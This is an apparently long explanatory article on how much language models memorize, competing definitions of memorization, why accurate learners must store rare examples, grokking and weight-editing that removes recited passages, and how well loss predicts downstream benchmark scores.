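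Two other estimates from 2026 are much lower. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits. In their longer runs, the most common string appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times. They counted a string as stored once a model predicted 90% of its digits correctly, and got about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for twelve-layer models. These low figures are not surprising, because the rare strings had few exposures and strings below the threshold were not counted at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small two-layer transformers that had to learn a random label for each input, and got 0.785 bits per parameter.

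| What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings of 64 tokens | about 3.6 |
| Random biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Random biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Random facts, up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Random binary strings of unequal frequency | about 0.5 to 1 |
| Random labels | about 0.785 |

Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters in all of these studies except that of Basareh and colleagues, but the number of bits per parameter depends on what a model stores and how it trains. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on the two best-known figures, 2 and 3.6, to relate a model's size to the facts it can store. The lower estimates suggest that this range is too narrow for facts a model has seen only a few dozen times.

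How fast a model memorizes also changes during training. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones partway through, and their models memorized the new strings faster than they had the old ones. The largest one-layer model stored some of the new strings after a single exposure. The models had largely forgotten the original strings by the end of training, so a measurement taken then can miss much of what a model held earlier.

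### Two thousandths of a bit per token

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Averaged over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. The disagreement about capacity makes little difference to this average, which would be below 0.01 bits per token even if all 16 bits of every parameter stored training data.

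In a model of this kind, nearly all of the fall in average training loss must come from information the model uses repeatedly, rather than from memorized details that occur only once. The reused information includes rules of grammar, but also facts and passages that appear on many pages. Guessing among 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits per token, and a good model needs about 3. That drop of more than 12 bits per token is over a thousand times the most the parameters could reduce it by if each stored bit were useful only once.

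The average is a poor guide to any particular passage, because a model can store some text in full and nearly all of the rest not at all. If a passage takes 3 bits per token under the reference, 28.8 billion bits are enough to store 9.6 billion tokens word for word. That is less than a thousandth of the corpus, but as long as tens of thousands of novels. A real model can't use all its capacity this way, since it also has to store what it has learned about the language. Morris and colleagues also used the ratio of data to capacity to predict how well membership inference (deciding whether a given example was in the training set) works.

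### When text outgrows the model

Unlike random strings, text can become more predictable without being stored. Morris and colleagues trained models on samples of different sizes from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They first removed duplicates, which would inflate the estimate. If a 128-bit key appears on 20 pages and the model stores it once, adding up the savings on every page gives 2,560 bits instead of 128.

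Models trained on small samples mostly memorized them. Once a sample contained more information than a model could hold, unintended memorization fell as the sample grew further, and the model began to generalize. At about the same point, held-out loss began to show double descent, a pattern in which loss falls, rises and then falls again as a model or its training set grows. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without enough room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which forces it to learn what they have in common.

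An earlier version of *How much can language models memorize?* (2026) described this turning point as the start of "grokking", in which a model fits its training data long before it does well on held-out data. The abstract of the published version no longer uses the word.

Song and Ye show that a model can generalize before it fills its capacity to memorize. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible problems. Some of the smaller models had more than enough capacity to memorize the training answers, but they learned to divide without memorizing those answers first. Grokking appeared only in larger models.

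Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long a model takes to memorize with how long it takes to learn the rule. They measured memorization time with random labels, and it rose steeply with the share of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. By their fitted formula, memorizing takes about 37 passes over the data when the labels would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A small model can therefore learn the rule long before it could have memorized the answers, while a large model memorizes quickly and may learn the rule later. The model size at which the two times were equal predicted fairly well where grokking began, although it was off by a consistent amount.

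Web text has no single compact rule like the one for division modulo a prime, so reaching full capacity may still cause the change in the FineWeb experiments. But the double descent in those experiments shows only that the two happen together.

### Rival definitions of memorization

Morris and colleagues started from a definition that Brown and others proposed in 2021. It uses the mutual information between the training set and the trained model, which is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other, given the true distribution of the data. For random strings, the result is the same as before. But mutual information is an average over all the training sets that could have been drawn, so it can't give a figure for one passage in one model. Morris and colleagues replaced it with Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to individual strings.

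Much of the work on privacy uses a simpler test, in which a researcher gives the model the beginning of a training example and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) defines discoverable memorization this way. The test needs no reference model, but it misses partial storage because a single wrong token counts as a failure. It also counts text as memorized when the model can work it out. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which many models can do whether or not they trained on that exact text.

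Counterfactual memorization is the difference that one example makes to a model's performance on that same example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x after training with x − average accuracy on x after training without x

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trained 400 models on each of three datasets. Each model saw a random quarter of about 2 million documents, so about 100 of the 400 saw any given document. A document's score is the average accuracy of the models that saw it in predicting its tokens, minus the average accuracy of those that didn't. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, one of the highest scores. A report on stock options that followed a standard template scored 0.04, because models could predict it from similar reports.

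Duplicates have the same effect as templates. Suppose a key appears on 20 pages. If a model trains on a random quarter of the corpus that excludes one of those pages, the chance that it also misses the other 19 is about 0.4%. Nearly all the models in the comparison have therefore trained on the key, so its counterfactual memorization is close to zero even if they can all reproduce it.

| Text in the training data | Word-for-word completion | Counterfactual memorization | Unintended memorization |
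|---|---|---|---|
| A key on one page, stored in full | Yes | High | About 128 bits |
| A key on one page, with 100 of its 128 bits stored | No | Fairly high | About 100 bits |
| A key on 20 pages, stored in full | Yes | Almost none | About 128 bits, or none if the reference has stored it too |
| The numbers from 1 to 1,000 | Yes | Almost none | Almost none |

Ghosh and colleagues compared definitions of memorization on the same training runs, using a 7-billion-parameter model and strings from an artificial grammar. They followed three strings that appeared with different frequencies. When a string counted as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes, and the other two after 10 and 12. Counterfactual memorization gave the opposite order. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with other strings, so a model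 can predict it fairly well without having trained on it, and training on the string itself takes longer to make a difference.

### The reference decides what counts

The main difference between the rival definitions is what a model should be able to predict without having seen an example. Morris and colleagues use a reference model to determine this, but real text has no exact reference like the one for random strings.

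The experiments on FineWeb used two kinds of reference model. One had the same number of parameters as the model being tested but was trained on the full dataset. The other, called an oracle, could be much larger and had the lowest loss available. Measured against the oracle, a small model's memorization rose at first as its training set grew. It then fell as the model began to generalize and its predictions of its training text became, on average, worse than the oracle's.

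Suppose a model has stored the 15 bits of a person's date of birth. If the reference model's training text contained nothing about this person, all 15 bits count as unintended memorization. A larger reference model trained on more pages may predict the date just as well as the tested model, and the count then drops to zero. The date is now classed as general knowledge, although the tested model hasn't changed. The same can happen to a private passage if the reference model's training text includes it.

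A weak reference model causes the opposite error. If the reference can't add, a model that can will need about 11 fewer bits than the reference for each of the 1,000 sums in the corpus, and its skill at addition will be counted as about 11,000 bits of memorization. This error is especially hard to avoid for the strongest models, because no better model is available as a reference.

One remedy would be to subtract the savings on new text of the same kind, much as Donoway and colleagues subtract held-out loss. This would cancel the savings that come from skill at adding, but dates of birth would still count as memorized if the new text were about other people and as general knowledge if it were about the same people.

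Ghosh and colleagues use a reference more specific to each example. To measure what they call contextual memorization, they train a second model on the same data without a given string and record the lowest loss it reaches on that string during training. They count the string as memorized once the original model's loss on it falls below this reference. The reference therefore depends on what a model could have learned from the rest of the data. Training a new model for every string would take too much compute, so in most of their experiments they estimate the reference from unseen strings of similar frequency.

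Even this baseline changes with the training data. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the training set from 16 strings to 1,024, the models learned the grammar better and could predict more of each string without having seen it. Contextual memorization fell, while the share of strings below a fixed loss threshold rose. Using a fixed threshold without a baseline doesn't solve the problem either. At the best point in training, a threshold of 0.2 classified nearly all the strings in a predictable language as memorized. It classified none of the strings in a less predictable language as memorized, although the models had memorized nearly all of them by the contextual measure.

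## Are memorized content and learned rules separate things in a model?

Much of what appears in ordinary text is neither purely a general pattern nor purely a detail to be stored, but comparing a model with a reference assumes that the model's knowledge divides into these two kinds.

Suppose a random 128-bit key appears on 50 pages of a corpus. Encoding it from scratch on every page takes 6,400 bits. A model that stores the key uses 128 bits, plus a few to record which account it opens, and then needs almost no further bits to encode it on all 50 pages. The best two-part code therefore puts the key in the model, so the key counts as structure even though it follows no rule. If the key appeared on only one page, it would count as noise. So would a date of birth that appeared only once, even though knowing the date helps predict new pages about that person.

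Incompressible, memorized and useless strings are easy to confuse. A string is incompressible if it has no description shorter than itself. A model has memorized a string if it can predict the string only because it trained on it. A string is useless if storing it doesn't improve predictions on new text. A key that appears on only one page is incompressible and useless, and a model can reproduce it only by memorizing it. A key repeated on several pages and a person's date of birth are also incompressible, and a model also has to memorize them, but they are useful. A list of answers to sums is compressible, but a network may memorize it anyway.

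| Content | Does a shorter rule produce it? | Does storing it help on new text? | Place in the best two-part code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key on one page | No | No | Data part |
| A key on 50 pages | No | Yes, if it keeps appearing | Model |
| A date of birth on one page | No | Yes, on pages about that person | Data part |
| The answers to 1,000 sums | Yes | Hardly at all | Neither, because a program for addition replaces them |

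The two-part code sorts these strings by how often they recur in the corpus. A string helps on new text only if it comes up again, and a single occurrence isn't enough to predict that.

### Why accurate learners may have to memorize

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses this uncertainty to explain why accurate image classifiers fit even the odd and mislabeled examples in their training data. The theory treats data as a mixture of many small groups, such as pictures of one bird species from a certain angle and in certain surroundings. A few groups are common, but a long tail of rare ones each contribute one picture to the training set, or none.

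If a group makes up about one in n of all pictures, a training set of n pictures will contain roughly one example of it. Memorizing that example's label improves predictions on the whole group. If the group is far rarer, memorizing its only example brings almost no benefit. A single picture isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner has to memorize the useless labels to benefit from the useful ones.

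Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training samples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the samples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their kind. In the next 50,000 samples, each of these kinds will appear 0.47 times on average, so together they make up about 8% of new data. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that ignores the single training samples will get nine-tenths of those new samples wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate. The best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, because it has to guess the labels of kinds it has never seen.

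The general theorem is

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

with τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a kind, E is the average over the possible frequencies, and n is the number of samples. The ratio τ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example, τ is 0.47/50,000. If no kinds had frequencies near 1/n, τ would be negligible and a learner could safely ignore single examples.

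Feldman's definition of label memorization, like counterfactual memorization, compares training with the example to training without it. The theorem therefore requires labels that the learner can't work out from the rest of the data. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know in advance which groups of examples are common, and that learning one member of a group helps with the others.

Some indirect evidence comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one example can affect a model. Image classifiers trained with this guarantee reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without it. Private training also adds random noise, which may make common patterns harder to learn, so the lack of memorization may not explain the whole gap.

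A label that occurs only once counts as noise in the two-part code, but a learner that leaves out all such labels predicts new data less well than it could. Leaving out dates of birth likewise raises held-out loss, and such cases are common if text has a long tail.

Measuring how strongly a model has memorized an example doesn't show whether the example is useful. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, points out that training on a mislabeled or low-quality example strongly affects a model's prediction on that same example, just as training on a useful rare one does. Researchers can tell useful examples from bad ones only by checking whether they also improve predictions on other data.

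### Storing irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that accurate learners must sometimes store nearly everything about an example, including details irrelevant to the task, and not just its label, which is only a few bits long.

In one of their tasks, the learner sorts strings of bits into clusters. Each cluster has its own set of positions where all members share the same bits, and the remaining bits are random. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits, the members of a cluster share 100 of them, and the learner has seen one member. A second member will match it on the 100 shared positions and, by chance, on about half of the other 900, for a total of about 550. An unrelated string will match it on about 500 positions, with a standard deviation of about 16. A model that has stored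 the whole example can therefore recognize new members reliably.

The learner can't store just the 100 shared bits, because a single example doesn't reveal where they are. If it stored 100 positions at random, it would find about 55 matches in a new member and about 50, give or take 5, in an unrelated string, so it would often confuse the two. An accurate model has to store most of the 1,000 bits, although 900 of them are irrelevant.

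Brown and colleagues consider datasets in which a large share of the examples are the only ones from their clusters. For n examples of d bits each, they prove that any model with close to the best possible accuracy must hold at least a fixed fraction of the dataset's nd bits. This amount excludes anything the model has learned about the clusters, and the result applies to any architecture or training method. They prove a similar result for a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text. The theorems don't show that anyone could efficiently recover the stored examples from the model.

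More examples reduce the need to memorize. In the clusters above, ten members would agree on the 100 shared positions and on only about two others, so the learner could forget nearly all the irrelevant bits. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) found that for such clusters, the memorization needed for accuracy falls about fourfold with each additional example, as long as there are few examples. For clusters of points scattered around a center in a bell-shaped distribution, it falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. They also prove that in a mixture of many clusters, those with the fewest training examples contribute most to memorization.

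They connect this to language models through the models' internal representations of text. Contexts with similar meanings lie close together in these representations and tend to have the same next token, so they form clusters, many with few examples. The analogy is plausible, but they didn't measure it in a language model.

The proofs by Brown and colleagues also assume that the clusters are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language. In real text, what a model learns about one person or place often helps with another. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the theorems to hold whenever useful and irrelevant details occur together and the learner can't tell which is which. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. The theory shows that memorizing can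 be necessary for accuracy, but not how much of a given language model's memorization is necessary.

### Grammar first, then facts by frequency

Pan and colleagues studied what a language model of limited size should keep when it can't keep everything that might be useful. They used their Syntax-Knowledge model, a simplified process for generating text. For each sentence, the process picks a fact, such as Alice's birth on January 1, 2000, and then a wording suited to that kind of fact, such as "was born on" or "entered the world on". The rules for wording stay fixed as the corpus grows, but new facts keep appearing.

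The more often a topic has come up, the more likely the next sentence is to return to it. After m sentences on K topics, the next one returns to a topic that has come up c times with probability (c − α)/(m + β), and starts a new topic with probability (β + αK)/(m + β). The constants α and β determine how often new topics appear. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, after 100 sentences on 10 topics, a topic that has come up 40 times has a 39% chance of coming up next, and the chance of a new topic is about 6%. Over time, this produces a few very common topics and many rare ones.

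Pan and colleagues then derived how the best learner's excess loss, the part above the entropy of the text, depends on the number of sentences N. Apart from logarithmic terms, it is at most

A/N^(1−α) + B/N

where the term with A comes from facts, and the term with B comes from syntax. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many sentences cut the syntax term by a factor of 100 but the fact term by a factor of only 10. The learner therefore masters grammar early, and most of its later progress comes from learning facts.

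A second theorem concerns an ideal model that knows the true distribution but can store only C bits. The model does best by giving the most bits to common topics and none to topics below a cutoff rank proportional to C. The two-part code doesn't limit the size of the model in this way. A date that appears 500 times clearly counts as structure, but a small model may leave it out because more frequent facts fill its capacity.

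To test these predictions, they generated profiles of 400,000 fictional people with six attributes each, including date of birth, university and employer. They wrote each attribute using 50 sentence templates, and some people appeared far more often than others. They then trained models with between 3.4 million and 253 million parameters for four passes over 1.45 billion tokens.

They divided the facts into four classes by frequency and measured the held-out loss on each. In the smallest models, only the loss on the most frequent facts fell. The loss on rarer facts began to fall only in larger models. During a training run, the loss on all four classes fell at first, as the model learned the sentence forms, and then fell sooner for frequent facts than for rare ones.

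A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently hallucinated (gave made-up answers) about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made over the data. This threshold was lower for larger models. Attributes with less variety, such as a person's major, were easier to learn than others.

The gradual improvement depended on some people appearing more often than others. When every person appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat as the models grew, dropped sharply at a critical size and then levelled off. Pan and colleagues suggest this happened because no fact stood out for a small model to learn first.

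They found a similar threshold in models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. On PopQA, a question set covering many obscure facts, the smaller models couldn't answer questions about facts that were rare in the training data, while the larger ones could answer some.

These experiments support the predicted order of learning, but they don't show that a network stores grammar and facts in separate places. The Syntax-Knowledge model separates the two by design, and it has no component for reasoning.

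### Removing narrowly used weights

Researchers can look for a separation between memorized content and learned rules by removing part of a trained network and testing what it can still do. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) chose what to remove based on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction.

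The loss on a single memorized passage is very steep in some parameter directions, because a small change to the parameters can ruin an exact recitation. But each of these directions matters to only a few passages, so it is nearly flat when the loss is averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that many texts rely on stay moderately steep in the average.

Computing all the curvatures of a large network is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the numbers entering it and how the loss depended on the numbers leaving it. From these records they calculated one set of principal directions for the inputs, v_j, and another for the outputs, u_i. Any weight matrix is a sum of components built from pairs of these directions:

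W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

A component's estimated curvature is the product of two numbers, one for the strength of each of its two directions. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. It was applied to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public.

The researchers tested the edit on passages they had collected that the model could recite. Given the first 64 tokens of a passage, the model produced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases before the edit and 3.4% after it. The method doesn't need a list of passages to forget, although the researchers used some memorized passages to choose the layers. The edit also reduced exact recall of famous historical quotations, which had played no part in this choice, from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which uses a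 list of memorized passages to learn which parameters to switch off, left recall of the quotations at 60%.

Abilities other than recitation suffered to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
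| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The model's accuracy fell most on rare facts. It hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. This fits the frequency order that Pan and colleagues found, because few texts use the parts of the network that support a rare fact.

The result for mathematics is harder to interpret. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized many sums, in which case the edit deleted stored answers. Or it may have had a precise procedure for addition that relied on parameters few other tasks use. If so, the edit removed a learned rule along with the memorized passages. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

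The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its held-out perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. This means the loss rose by about 0.26 bits per token, so some of what the edit removed had helped the model predict new text.

The opposite happened in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of its training images, and the network memorized most of them. After a similar edit, the share of random labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and it gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This is consistent with Feldman's theory, because memorizing a wrong label can do harm when the training data has plenty of correctly labeled examples of the same kind.

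Even before the edit, the separation was only partial. In one layer of the language model, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded about 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both groups were active on both kinds of text.

Curvature may not be essential to the result either. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest components of the weight matrices without using text to estimate curvature, did about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model. It cut recitation to 3.0% and recall of the quotations to 17.5%. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature method was clearly better on the quotations, leaving 27.7% intact, while the simpler edit left 39.6%. Merullo and colleagues also warn that memorized passages may return after further training, so the edit may suppress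 some of them without erasing them.

Curvature has a similar limitation in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how the loss curves as the image changes, instead of as the parameters change. This curvature can show when a model as a whole has started to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

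### From stored answers to a rule

Grokking shows memorization and rule learning more clearly, because a network first memorizes a set of answers and later learns the rule that produces them. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured a network's complexity before, during and after this change.

Researchers trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The networks trained on 20% of the 12,769 possible problems. Memorizing these 2,554 answers would take about 17,400 bits, since it takes 6.8 bits to specify one of 113 possible answers. A program for the rule can be very short. The networks soon got every training problem right but failed on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new problems rose to 100%.

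Simply compressing the file of parameters doesn't reveal this change. Much of the file is random detail left over from the starting values and from training, so its compressed size barely varies. DeMoss and colleagues adapted the approach that Aaronson and colleagues had used for coffee and cream, which was to blur the details and then compress what remains. In a network, the loss can determine which details matter. They looked for the simplest set of parameters θ′ whose loss stays within a tolerance ε of the original:

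complexity = min { K(θ′) : |L(θ) − L(θ′)| < ε }

Here θ is the original parameters, L is the loss, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, which they replaced with the size of a compressed file. To find a small file, they simplified the weight matrices, rounded the parameters and ran an ordinary compression program. They tried many settings and kept the smallest file that met the tolerance. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from direct compression.

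Measured this way, complexity rose while the networks memorized the answers and fell as they learned the rule. The same pattern appeared for all four arithmetic operations and for several choices of ε. The measured complexity could show which solution a network was using, which training accuracy couldn't do because it was perfect both before and after the change. But rounding the parameters without also simplifying the matrices gave estimates about twice as large, which missed the pattern in some of the networks.

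The networks that learned the rule were trained with penalties or noise that discourage complex solutions. Networks trained without these stayed complex and never learned it. They could have kept memorizing indefinitely, since the training loss doesn't reward a network for replacing a correct list of answers with a shorter rule. But such penalties aren't always necessary, as *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) notes that other researchers have observed grokking in networks trained without them.

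That paper also describes grokking in other kinds of models and proposes a general explanation. If complex solutions that fit the training data are easy to reach from the starting point and simple ones are not, a model will find a complex solution first and may move to a simple one later. It doesn't claim that all grokking happens this way. Memorization is also not a necessary stage, since Song and Ye's small networks learned to divide without memorizing the answers first.

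Other measures of complexity appear to show the same change. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes the Linear Mapping Number, which tracks the simplification during grokking, unlike the overall size of the parameters. But none of these measures gives the true length of the rule in a network. Even after complexity had fallen, DeMoss and colleagues' compressed networks were too large, given the small number of training problems, to provide a useful guarantee about accuracy on new ones.

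### How sharp is the boundary?

The boundary between memorized answers and a learned rule is sharp in modular arithmetic, because one short rule covers every problem and a stored answer to one problem doesn't help with another. Most of what a language model does is less clear-cut. The evidence suggests a scale from passages a model can only recite to skills it can apply to any text, with facts and arithmetic in between. Merullo and colleagues also describe a continuum. In their sheep problem, the model had to read a story, plan the steps and add three numbers, and the edit damaged only the addition, which shows that a single answer can draw on several parts of the continuum.

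Grammar and facts also share a network's limited capacity. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues taught new facts to models that had already learned many. When the original facts had filled only half of a model's capacity, it retained almost all of them, whether the new facts came in a familiar format or as questions and answers. When the original facts had exceeded the model's capacity by 20%, its accuracy on them was 85.1% after training in the familiar format and 78.5% after training on questions and answers. Pan and colleagues think learning the new format used up capacity that had held facts.

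Memorized examples can also help a network learn or keep a rule. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes experiments in which frequently repeated examples helped networks develop mechanisms that they then applied to rarer ones. It also points out that memorizing penguins as an exception lets a model keep a simple rule for other birds. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine memorized rare examples to handle combinations it has never seen.

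Memorized content can also interfere with reasoning. The essay notes that when language models are given a famous brainteaser with its logic changed to make it easy, they often give the answer to the original. A model may make this kind of error only on problems that resemble the famous one and still reason correctly about others. A test that uses only well-known puzzles would therefore underestimate the model's reliance on memory if the puzzles are unchanged, and its ability to reason if they are slightly altered.

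## How far can loss forecast what a model will be able to do?

Large training runs are expensive, so developers try to forecast a model's abilities from smaller ones. They usually first use a scaling law to predict held-out loss from the planned amount of compute, then use a second curve, fitted to existing models, to convert that loss into scores on tasks such as answering exam questions or writing code. The second step is much less reliable than the first, partly because loss doesn't show what a model has learned.

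### From compute to loss to scores

The first step works well if researchers tune the small models carefully. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. The law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but they couldn't get a usable one with only 4 or 16. Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Even with good tuning, small errors grow when researchers extend the curve far beyond the model sizes they fitted it to.

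For the second step, researchers often fit an S-shaped curve:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

L is the loss, g is the score from guessing, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k determines how steep the curve is. On a test with four options per question, g is 25%. If m is 2 nats and k is 10, a model with a loss of 2.4 nats scores 26%, one with a loss of 2.0 scores 63%, and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 91%. If a developer's models all have losses above 2.4, they will all score between 25% and 26%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can cause differences that large, so the developer can learn almost nothing about m or k from these scores.

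Researchers can measure a model's loss on the correct answers instead of its score. That loss changes smoothly even while the model's score is no better than chance, but researchers still have to convert the loss into a score.

### How memorization distorts the forecast

Memorizing strings that never recur, such as the random keys, doesn't lower held-out loss, so it doesn't make forecasts based on that loss too optimistic. These forecasts go wrong when the same text appears in both the training data and the test data.

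Suppose 2% of the held-out text consists of near-copies of training pages. A model has a loss of 3 bits per token on new text but only 0.1 on the near-copies, because it has memorized them. Its average loss is then 2.94 bits instead of 3. This difference of 0.06 bits, or 0.04 nats, is larger than many that developers use to choose between models. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, since near-copies may differ only in a date or a heading.

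Test questions can also leak into training data (test-set contamination). If a model can answer half of the questions on a 1,000-question test, and it has memorized the answers to 100 of the test's questions from its training data, its score rises from 50% to 55% without any new ability. Larger models can memorize text they have seen less often, so they may gain more from the leak than small ones. The curve will then show an improvement with scale that wouldn't carry over to new questions. The size of this effect also depends on training settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* cites earlier work in which weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update, made models forget benchmark questions they had seen.

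Unlike memorizing noise, memorizing recurring facts improves predictions on new text, but the resulting fall in loss is weak evidence of other abilities. Over a million held-out tokens, a fall of 0.01 bits per token saves 10,000 bits. A model could save that much by learning to add, if that saved 11 bits on each of about 900 sums in the text, or by memorizing about 670 dates of birth, if each saved 15 bits. The loss would be the same, but only learning to add would improve the model's score on an arithmetic test. If Pan and colleagues are right that learners master grammar early and then mostly pick up rarer and rarer facts, it would be wrong to assume that each further fall in loss brings the same mix of abilities as the last.

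### What the irreducible loss means

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on E, the irreducible loss, because it determines how much room a model has left to improve. Researchers estimate E by extrapolating far beyond the models used to fit the curve, not by measuring it, though they often treat it as the entropy of text.

Qin and colleagues estimated E at 1.35 nats per token from their models, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the 1.69 and 1.82 that others got from the Chinchilla experiments, because the text and the tokens differ. But the interval is 0.6 nats wide, while by the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.16 nats above E.

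In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) converted the figure of 1.69 nats per token to about 0.54 bits per character and compared it with other estimates for English.

| Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | about 0.54 |
| People guessing the next letter (Shannon, 1951) | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Compression, extrapolated to an unlimited codebook | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Best compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, as of January 2024 | at most 0.86 |

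The Chinchilla figure is near the bottom of these ranges. It could still be right, since the methods used different texts, but there is no good way to check. Compression gives only upper limits on entropy, as it does for Kolmogorov complexity, and a lower limit requires strong assumptions about the source. Liu points out that Shannon's lower limit holds only if the people guessing are ideal predictors and the language follows a simple statistical model.

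A comment on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post about forecasting from scaling laws, argues that E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one kind of data, would approach in the limit, and needn't have anything to do with the entropy of text. On this view, another architecture could have a lower E. This is the safer reading, because a fit to one family of models contains no information about what a different family could learn.

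### Where loss tracks ability

The best evidence that loss predicts ability comes from models trained on the same data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They changed one feature at a time and plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks.

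Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one corpus moved it slightly. Changing the model size, context length, optimizer settings or even the architecture, from a transformer to the very different Mamba, made little or no difference. Two models with the same training data and the same loss therefore had nearly the same loss on the answers, even if they differed in size, architecture or training settings.

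However, a smooth curve for loss on the answers doesn't guarantee a smooth curve for accuracy. On a set of hard science questions, one group of Mamba models never did better than guessing, yet the formula fitted their loss on the correct answers as well as it did elsewhere.

Qin and colleagues tested whether loss still predicts ability when training text is repeated. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh text, on text repeated many times, and on text mixed with paraphrases of itself. When they plotted average accuracy on five tasks against held-out loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. For mathematics, trivia and programming, where models this small score close to chance, they plotted the loss on correct answers instead, and the runs again fell on a single curve.

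This result is reassuring because repetition gives a model more opportunity to memorize its training text, yet held-out loss was no worse a guide to the repeated runs' average performance. But the models were small, their text all came from one corpus, and a gain on one task can offset a decline on another in the average.

### Where it fails

Scores on individual tasks are much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

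The 39% describes one set of models and isn't a general success rate. Some of the failures depend on how researchers run the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend, but another group found one using models that covered a wider range of losses. On CommonsenseQA, scores improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from.

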